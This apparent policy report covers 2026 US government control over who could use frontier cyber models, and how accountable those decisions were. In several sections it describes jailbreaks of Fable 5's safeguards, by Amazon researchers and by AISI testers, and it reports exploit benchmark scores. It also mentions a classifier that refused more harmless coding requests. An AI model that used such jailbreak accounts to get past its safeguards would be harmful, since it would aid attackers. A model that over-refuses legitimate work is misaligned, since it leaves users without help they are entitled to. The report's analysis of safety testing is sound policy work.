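# Public accountability for private decisions about access to frontier AI models

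## How access to frontier models came to be decided in private

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies, known as developers or labs, train such models and sell access to them. Two American developers were central to the events of 2026: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

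Until that year, these companies mostly decided for themselves who could use a new model, when and on what terms. Then US security and trade officials began to share in these decisions, and in some cases took them over. They acted through letters to individual companies, phone calls, a classified threshold and an unpublished White House framework. Businesses, cyber defenders and allied governments that relied on the models usually learned of a decision afterwards, often from the press. People now disagree about whether these outsiders should have standing in such decisions, which could mean a right to be told, to be heard, to get reasons or to go to court.

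### Why a model can vanish overnight

A model's weights are the numerical parameters it acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, and nobody can take back the copies that people download. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on servers that they or their cloud partners control. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a customer of such a model sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. According to Tech Policy Press, the technology stays centralised while the capability becomes available worldwide.

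A product built on such a service therefore stops working once the developer cuts off access. A government can reach millions of users without having to find them, by giving one order to one company in its jurisdiction. Writing in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* while one such cutoff was in force, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the American position to China's control of magnets or Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz.

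### Accountability and the two kinds of standing

Political scientists commonly define accountability as a relation in which a decision-maker must explain itself to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A minister is accountable in this sense to a parliamentary committee, and an agency to a court. A company that explains its decision in a blog post is not accountable in this sense unless someone who reads the post has the power to make it answer for the decision.

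Legal standing is the right to have a court hear one's case. In US federal courts, a claimant must show an injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that the court could remedy. Procedural standing is a looser term for a recognised right to notice, reasons, comment or consultation, whether or not one can sue. A firm that loses access to a model may have legal standing and still have received no warning or explanation. Conversely, thousands of people can comment on an agency's draft rule, though most of them could never sue over it.

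### The first list of users

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In tests it had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser, and it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release. At this stage Anthropic itself chose who got access, and through a programme called Project Glasswing it let about 50 organisations use the model on their own systems so that they could repair weaknesses before attackers found them.

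Later that spring Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. The White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which relayed an anonymous official's remarks to Bloomberg. The official cited the risk of misuse, a reasonable concern given that a small group of unauthorised users had got into Mythos on the day of the announcement. The official also said that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was in talks with officials about bringing in more parties.

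The second ground is awkward because the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, was among the users of Mythos. If the anonymous official described the objection correctly, the government was asking for a say over other customers partly because it was a customer itself. No public document set out the objection, and no statute or order then in force gave the White House a role in choosing Anthropic's users.

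Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. The dispute gave outsiders a reason to suspect the government's motives in June, and the government published little that could have confirmed or dispelled that suspicion.

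### Executive Order 14409

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns defending federal computer systems. Section 3 and two general provisions near the end deal with access.

Under section 3(a), officials had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cyber defence agency and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The clause does not mention customers, foreign governments or the public.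 The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed the missing definition of a covered model among the details Congress might want to consider.

Section 3(b) is the origin of the voluntary framework. Officials were to design it with developers, who would then be able to do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered one;
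- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to select the trusted partners who get the model early.

The 30-day review period in the text ends with the release to trusted partners, not with the public release, as some press accounts describe. The text sets no fixed interval between the two releases. The clause also has no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, no application procedure and no provision for organisations that are turned down. It does provide for confidentiality and nondisclosure, to protect the developer's property and the government's methods.

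Trump specified in section 3(c) of the order that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Just Security pointed out that he could not lawfully have created such a scheme without an existing statute or a new law, and the order invokes no existing statute for one. The Congressional Research Service noted that the voluntary arrangement would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

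Under Section 5(c), the provision that bears most directly on standing, the order creates no right or benefit, "substantive or procedural", that anyone can enforce against the United States. Such clauses are routine in executive orders. Because of this one, a company left off the partner list or a developer that thinks the threshold is wrong cannot base a claim on the order itself. Section 5(a), also routine, preserves the authority that other laws give government departments. The Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days later.

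### The June 12 letter and the shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately notifies one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce does not publish these letters and had sent them fairly regularly to makers of semiconductors and chip equipment about particular customers in China. This letter was unprecedented in its breadth. Bloomberg obtained a copy and reported its terms in an article carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic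 warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence before giving either of two AI models to any foreign person anywhere, and violations carried criminal and civil penalties. The requirement also covered "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, and so it applied to Anthropic's foreign staff.

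Lutnick gave no factual basis. He cited a regulation on items that an adversary's military intelligence might use and, as Gizmodo noted, did not mention cybersecurity. It is doubtful that the export rules cover a hosted model, and the Harvard Law Review essay called the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply with the directive. It switched off both models for everyone and announced this the same evening in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). On June 30, it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. One user, Charlie Bullock, told Breaking Defense (2026) that he had been working with the model at five and found it gone by eight. According to The State of AI, the models disappeared from corporate systems in finance,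 healthcare and infrastructure. Before the G7 summit, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a warning about relying on American technology.

Responsibility for the shutdown is split between the government and Anthropic. The government's letter restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic cut off Americans as well to comply. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials wanted the model gone for everyone and knew that compliance would have that effect. This is an inference, but a reasonable one given the deadline. An American customer seeking an explanation could have been referred back and forth, because Anthropic was obeying the government and the government had never told Anthropic to cut off Americans.

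The public learned of the order from Anthropic. A US official then confirmed to reporters that Commerce had sent a letter (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)), and Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. By June 18, six days after the order, the department had still not explained itself. That day, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress with an interest in AI policy sent Lutnick twelve questions (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They asked for the evidence, the names of the evaluators, and the regulation the department had used. They also asked whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, what would count as grounds for lifting the requirement, and who in the administration would decide.

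### What set it off

Three accounts of the trigger circulated at once, and Froman thought the public might never learn which was right.

The best documented one concerns a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its own safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found they could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities by asking it to read code and fix the flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. In its June 30 post, Anthropic confirmed the report's existence and substance but disputed its importance, saying that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and that several could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reached a similar one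 after reviewing an analysis of the Amazon research. Around a hundred security professionals signed a letter calling for the controls to be lifted.

What is known about how the report reached the government, and what officials made of it, comes from press accounts. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly raised it with the administration himself. One official told Axios that the administration had tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security systems were hardened. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Both accounts could be true, since a request to pause need not come with evidence.

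The second account starts with SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. In early June Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations to Glasswing, and Wired identified SK Telecom as one whose access worried officials because of alleged ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* relays the story that the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access and that Anthropic did so at once. White House officials told the Washington Post, as summarised by Financial News (2026), that Anthropic submitted a list of 111 organisations and then went beyond the scope the government had approved. According to the same Post reporting, cited in SBS Star's *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, officials had been considering export controls for weeks before the letter.

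All of this comes from unnamed people. South Korea's three main carriers denied any connection, and The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* traces the Post's claim to two anonymous officials. SK Telecom also said it had no ties to China, but Tom's Hardware found about $1.9 million in Chinese revenue in 2024, seven employees in the country and a remaining stake in an old joint venture. These ties are slight for a company of that size, although its parent group has much larger Chinese interests.

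The third account attributes the order to a feud. Jack Shanahan, a retired three-star general, told Breaking Defense that even if he accepted the jailbreak as a real concern, the order "still smacks of an ongoing vendetta" against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. No document supports this. The order's timing and single target are consistent with a feud, but also with a jailbreak that happened to affect one company.

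The jailbreak and the Korean carrier, SK Telecom, may both have mattered. Wired, as quoted in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, wrote that concerns about SK Telecom "appear to have compounded" when Amazon's report arrived. Later events suggest that the jailbreak was the issue that had to be resolved, because Anthropic spent the next two weeks building a defence against the Amazon technique and the controls were then lifted. They don't show why officials chose such a drastic measure. If the reason was distrust over SK Telecom, it is unclear why a better filter would have resolved it.

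### Back online, by list and then for everyone

On June 26, Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions in a second letter. He had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, and he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, which broke the story, described intense daily talks between the company and the government since the shutdown. Reuters reported that more than a hundred organisations were exempt.

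Fable 5, the version Anthropic had built to be safe for everybody, stayed unavailable for four more days, while selected institutions could use the version with fewer safeguards. This makes sense if one trusts those users more than the model's filters, but the government did not give that reason or the criteria for choosing the institutions.

Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. In the withdrawal letter, he cited Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. He kept the power to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) observed that the letter has no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no provision for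 notice, hearing or appeal. It added that the business customers whose work had stopped had no notice or input at any point.

Anthropic disclosed more about the settlement than the government did. The company described a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. It said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. It promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside government evaluators and a share of its computing power. Lutnick's public explanation was a post on X saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reported,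 but he did not say what this required of a model.

### A request instead of an order

On the same Friday as the partial release of Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that, at the Trump administration's request, it would release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that there were about 20 such customers and that OpenAI named none of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken with Lutnick two days before the announcement. OpenAI judged that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold but admitted some uncertainty, especially about the model in combination with other tools.

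OpenAI complied but said it did not want government control over access to become "the long-term default". It expected broader availability within weeks. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got access, without any law, process or oversight.

The public record shows no licence requirement or threat of penalties behind this restriction. But two weeks earlier, every developer had seen the government take a rival's product off the market in an evening. Spencer Fane's lawyers concluded that directives backed by criminal penalties had made the voluntary framework coercive in practice. Coercion is hard to prove in any one company's case, and OpenAI might have accepted a short delay anyway, as a precaution or to keep on good terms with officials. The argument still holds if refusing had become visibly risky.

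In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which organisations received new models early. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report that the government had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The White House answered that participation was voluntary. Two anonymous sources are weak evidence of a general practice. The June evidence is firmer because it includes OpenAI's own announcement and a letter from a cabinet secretary with a list attached. Officials did approve the early users of at least those two models. Participation can be voluntary even if the government approves partners, because the June 2 order lets developers choose whether to join the framework, and those who join select partners jointly with the government.

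### The framework nobody outside may read

The executive order's 60-day deadline passed on August 1. An official told CBS News that the framework was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On August 3, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The order requires the benchmark, but not the framework, to be classified, so withholding the framework was a separate choice.

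According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, by early September the large developers had seen a preview of the review framework, open-source developers had largely been left out, and a coalition from the left and the right was calling for its publication. A firm that knows what reviewers look for can plan a release around it, which gives it an advantage over smaller rivals that have to guess.

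Would-be users had the same trouble. Companies outside the administration's circle did not know how to get a place in the trusted partner programme, which gives its members a head start on everyone who waits for the public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called a place in the programme possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. The only public text on selection is the one clause in the June order.

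The framework was still unpublished on October 13, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed unknowns including which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework seems to have remained unpublished as of early December.

The administration disclosed more about a separate agreement. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described it as a continuation of self-regulation. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

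On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met company representatives to set deadlines. The White House announced the dates, and The Jerusalem Post reported them in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They are also to aim for a review by an independent board committee by the latter date. An auditor who answers to someone outside management would be a real step towards accountability for how models behave. However, the published milestones do not address who may use a model or give customers a say in that decision.

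The table sets out the main steps of 2026, with what is known of each.

| Step | Who decided | Who had a say beforehand | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: Mythos for about 50 organisations | Anthropic | Not documented | The programme and its purpose |
| Spring: objection to about 70 more | White House | Anthropic, in talks | Remarks by an anonymous official; Anthropic's reply |
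| June 2: Executive Order 14409 | President Trump | Agencies, Anthropic, other technology firms and trade groups | Full text of the order; the benchmark is classified |
| June 12: licence requirement | Commerce Secretary Lutnick | Amazon, through its report; Anthropic's part is disputed | Anthropic's statement that evening; the letter four days later, through Bloomberg |
| June 12: shutdown for all users | Anthropic, to comply | No customers, as far as is known | Anthropic's statement |
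| June 26: Mythos 5 for listed organisations | Lutnick | Anthropic | Parts of the letter, through the press |
| June 26: GPT-5.6 for about 20 customers | OpenAI, at the administration's request | OpenAI and Commerce | OpenAI's announcement, without the customers' names |
| June 30: end of the controls | Lutnick | Anthropic, Amazon, CAISI | A post on X; Anthropic's account; the commitments in outline |
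| August: voluntary framework | White House and security agencies | Large developers | That it exists |

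## The case for letting security officials decide in confidence

Officials argued for confidential access decisions in pieces during 2026, through letters, a post on X, conference remarks and a congressional hearing. Put together, their case has six premises:

1. Some models give a great deal of help to attackers.
2. Defenders need a head start with these models so that they can repair software first.
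3. A published threshold or reason would tell adversaries what to look for.
4. Only officials see the intelligence on who is trying to get hold of the models.
5. Delay can cause harm that nobody can undo.
6. Elected leaders answer for national security, and companies do not.

Someone who accepts all six has good reason to want a few officials to decide quickly and say little.

### The case in officials' words

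In the June 12 letter, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave a fuller account on X the next day. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" had found a jailbreak and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, but "Dario refused", according to ANI's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix* (2026). Sacks also argued that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon in need of regulation, so it could hardly dismiss a way around the barrier between that weapon and the public. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls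 were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, made the more general argument that defenders should have the technology "as quickly and at scale as possible", and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of adoption (CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026)). In September he said the US and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", and that anyone who falls behind in this race will struggle to catch up (CyberScoop's *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*).

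Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. He told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He declined to say whether the call had taken place.

Officials said less about the other premises. The White House order doesn't say why it classifies the benchmark, though the obvious inference is that officials worried about informing adversaries. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, came closest to stating the premise about who should answer for security when she posted that some things matter more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation". A company about to sell shares has a motive to play down a flaw in its main product.

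Several people outside government support parts of this approach. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane* proposes early access for vetted government teams and, in some cases, trusted operators of critical infrastructure. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the June 2 order but noted unresolved questions about how it would work. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations called the order a good start that needs more robust policy. Support for the government testing models and choosing early users does not necessarily imply support for doing so in secret.

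### How much the models help attackers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, is a useful check on Anthropic's claims because it has no product to sell. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes AISI's tests of the April version of Mythos. In one set of exercises, the model had to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden item. It succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had completed any exercise before April 2025. Mythos also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

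AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also became the first model to complete a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The publication includes AISI's February estimate that the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured in expert working time, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by so much that the tests could barely measure them. The estimate is rough because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

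The most detailed figures for Mythos 5 are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report published with the model on June 9. Anthropic ran the tests with all safeguards off.

| Test | Measure | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: build attacks on 41 known flaws in a browser engine | Share of 16 stages reached | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| Firefox 147: turn known crashes into a working attack | Share of attempts that fully succeed | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |
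| OSS-Fuzz: find flaws in open-source software without clues | Share of about 830 targets in which the model causes a memory fault | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
| CyberGym: reproduce a known flaw from a description | Share of 1,507 tasks | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |

The Mythos models are far better than Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's best model on general sale, at exploiting flaws, but only moderately better at finding them. The research group Epoch AI reached a similar view after combining about fifteen benchmarks. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), mostly on tests of exploitation. The evidence on discovery is less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but people were also searching harder because Anthropic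 had committed up to $100 million in free usage. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

All these tests are easier than a real attack on a well-defended target. AISI's simulated networks had no human defenders, and the model began with access to the network. When AISI added basic defences to a new simulation, no model completed it, although Mythos 5 often reached step 21 of 23. AISI judged that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly secured business networks once inside them. Many hospitals and town halls have networks that are similarly small and weakly secured.

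Later models have continued to improve. Anthropic found that Opus 5, released in July, was better at exploitation than Opus 4.8 but still substantially behind Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's cyber tests, according to that model's *System Card* (Anthropic, September 2026).

The premise therefore holds for Mythos, but not automatically for Fable 5, the version the public lost access to in June, because Fable 5 had classifiers that passed suspicious requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, the classifiers caught 407 of 410 attempts. An automated attacker built by Anthropic got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of harmful tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards.

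AISI's results were less reassuring. Within hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about attacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, though not reliably through a complete one. Anthropic wrote that it expected the safeguards to withstand "several days" of continuous attack by top experts. This was public three days before Lutnick's letter, and it supports the officials better than the Amazon report does. Sacks's argument depends on the jailbreak unlocking abilities that only Mythos has. If Anthropic is right that weaker public models could find the same flaws, Amazon's technique did not do that. AISI's work gave officials an independent reason to doubt that the safeguards would last.

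### Head starts and irreversible harm

Any head start for defenders will probably be short. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments put China either level already or slightly less than a year behind. In 2025, AISI found that models with downloadable weights trailed the leading models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months. Its later tests showed a narrower gap but did not cover models as strong as Mythos. GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, scored 71.4% on AISI's expert exercises, about the same as the 68.6% scored by an early version of Mythos Preview (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*).

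A short head start is a reason to get the model to many defenders quickly. The June 2 order supports this by mentioning rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. But officials objected to about 70 additional organisations in the spring, and the June letter led to a shutdown that left defenders without Mythos 5 for two weeks. Officials could fairly reply that every extra user gives thieves another way in. The intruders who reached Mythos in April used information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). The right number of partners therefore depends on balancing the risk of leaks against the risk of unrepaired software. Keeping the application process secret reduces neither risk, and a rural hospital is less likely than a large bank to have someone in Washington who can find out how to apply.

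The premise about irreversible harm is that officials can restore access later but cannot recall a stolen capability, so wrongly allowing access may do more damage than wrongly restricting it. Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *H* the harm that a restriction would prevent and *C* the loss that the restriction would cause. Restriction makes sense when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If *H* includes an attack on a power grid, or a foreign company training a copy of the model on its answers, restriction may be justified even when *p* is small.

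However, *C* includes the flaws that defenders fail to repair in the meantime, and a break-in through one of those is just as permanent. *C* also grows with every day of restriction, while *p* should rise or fall as investigators learn more. The argument is strongest on the first evening and needs new support after that. Lawfare noted that a blanket ban on foreign access would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's safeguards were insufficient, which the two sides disputed. Officials can cite urgency to justify acting before such a dispute is settled, but not to justify withholding their reasons a week later, when explaining them would no longer delay anything.

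### Who sees the intelligence, and who answers for the decision

Outsiders can do little to test the premise about intelligence. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. If the suspicion came from an intercepted message or an informant, officials may have been right to keep it even from Anthropic.

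The claim that officials know more is weaker if those with the relevant knowledge did not have to be consulted. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler said that "is-informed" letters do not need their formal sign-off and that this one had no interagency review. Politico reported that Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were on the calls with Amodei, so Commerce did not act alone. The government had also reportedly changed its mind. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, though officials could answer that Amazon's findings were new.

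The appeal to elected leaders is a strong argument against leaving everything to a company's executives, whom no voter can remove. The July hearing also showed some accountability. Members of both parties questioned Kessler while his bureau was asking them to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, so they could impose consequences. But the controls had already ended, and Kessler would not discuss the Amazon call. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy now comes through private letters to individual companies. Voters and Congress can judge only what they can find out, so the more officials withhold, the weaker their accountability becomes as a reason to trust them with the decision.

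### What has to stay secret

There is a strong case for keeping three kinds of information secret. Naming an intelligence source can destroy it. Publishing details of an unrepaired flaw or a working jailbreak helps imitators, but only until someone fixes the problem. Publishing an exact threshold, or the test tasks behind it, would let a developer tune a model to score just below the line and would show adversaries what the National Security Agency can measure.

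Even when officials decide in confidence, much of the surrounding information can be public. AISI and Anthropic publish test designs, scores and limitations without showing attackers what to do. Anthropic's report described what AISI's jailbreak achieved and how long it took, but left out the method. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that when criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model is over the threshold, and the public has no chance to comment. The framework allows developers to ask, as officials would point out, but customers can't.

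The government has also kept back information about the partner programme that involves no source, flaw or score:

- **Eligibility criteria.** Officials would probably say that published criteria let an adversary's front company shape its application to fit, and that criteria date quickly. Front companies are a real problem, but background checks exist to catch them. Cairncross's 48 hours may be a fair estimate for a technical threshold. A statement that water utilities qualify would last much longer.
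- **Number and type of partners.** A full list could show thieves where to look for a login. This is a decent argument for withholding some names, but not for withholding totals or sectors. Mozilla, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks have all discussed their use of Mythos openly.
- **Time limits.** A fixed release date might push officials to let a dangerous model out, or tell attackers when the defenders' advantage ends. A date by which officials must review a restriction does neither.
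- **Grounds for refusal.** Telling a company that it failed because of a foreign tie could expose how officials learned of the tie. Sometimes they would have to say nothing more than "security". Many refusals must have duller grounds, such as weak internal controls or a lack of room, and officials could state those safely.

Secrecy on these four points mostly protects the decision from challenge. It can hide both favouritism and honest mistakes, and it prevents officials who acted in good faith from proving that they did. The June dispute suggests that officials do not always think disclosing their reasons is dangerous. Lutnick gave no factual basis in his letter, but Sacks publicly described the jailbreak within a day.

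### The government's own computing needs

The spring objection to a wider Mythos programme also rested on the government's own need for computing power. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that compute was not a constraint, but The Next Web reported that the company was considering raising money partly to secure enough capacity to run Mythos at scale. A shortage would be a different reason to limit access than the risk of misuse. A hospital that has to wait because the National Security Agency has priority could pay more, use the model at night or accept a smaller allowance, but those options would not help a hospital that officials turn away as a security risk.

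Officials could argue that the government deserves priority because its work protects everybody. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that the Energy and Treasury departments could use the model to find weaknesses in the power grid and the financial system and help companies prepare. These uses may well justify reserving capacity, which governments often do by contract with suppliers. How heavily an intelligence agency uses a model may be secret, but the existence of a reservation and its effect on other customers need not be. An anonymous official had already disclosed the concern to the press.

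### Judging the June order by its withdrawal

Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days, which is not in itself an admission of error, since even a sound precaution ends once the fault is fixed. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him referring to the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, meaning the risks that the models would reach the wrong users. His wording leaves open that these risks may have been higher on June 12. Judging the decision fairly depends on what officials knew that day or could have quickly found out.

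Three later facts count against the original judgment. First, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was simple enough that officials could have asked for it within days. Second, Anthropic reported that CAISI had judged both the original and the improved safeguards favourably. Kessler had named CAISI as the body that makes the government's assessments, so either CAISI held a different view on June 12 or officials acted without waiting for its view. Third, by September Anthropic was letting every user of Fable 5.1, a stronger model, search source code for vulnerabilities, which was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. That was the company's choice and does not show what officials think of the risk.

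A short restriction of Fable 5 was defensible because AISI had found ways past the safeguards within hours, and Anthropic built a better classifier under pressure. The jailbreak does not explain why the letter also covered Mythos 5, which went only to chosen partners and had fewer safeguards to get around. Suspicion about one of those partners might explain it, but the officials who spoke publicly talked about the jailbreak.

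The evaluation that Kessler described to Congress would settle much of this. Disclosing its date, who wrote it and whether they compared Fable 5 with other public models would not reveal a source. It would not help an attacker either, because Anthropic has already outlined the technique and blocked it.

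## The case for leaving the choice to the developers

Until officials stepped in, the company that built a frontier model chose its users, and some people think it still should. They think a developer should select customers by contract and under a published safety policy. Officials could test the model and warn the developer about a customer, but the developer would make the decision. *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, comes close to this position. Anthropic and OpenAI hold milder versions of it, and both run access programmes that show how it works in practice.

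### How the developers select users

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners for Mythos, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the security firm CrowdStrike. It described about 40 others only as organisations that build or maintain critical software. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme, but the announcement gave other companies no way to apply. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that these companies spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic instead.

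On October 6, Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants through an expanded Cyber Verification Program and began moving Glasswing members into the top tier. OpenAI admits users to its Daybreak security products through a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, which has had two tiers since August. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and on OpenAI's help pages.

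| Tier | Who may apply | Main checks | What approved users may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration; description of the work; basic account security | Respond to incidents, analyse malware, find and confirm flaws |
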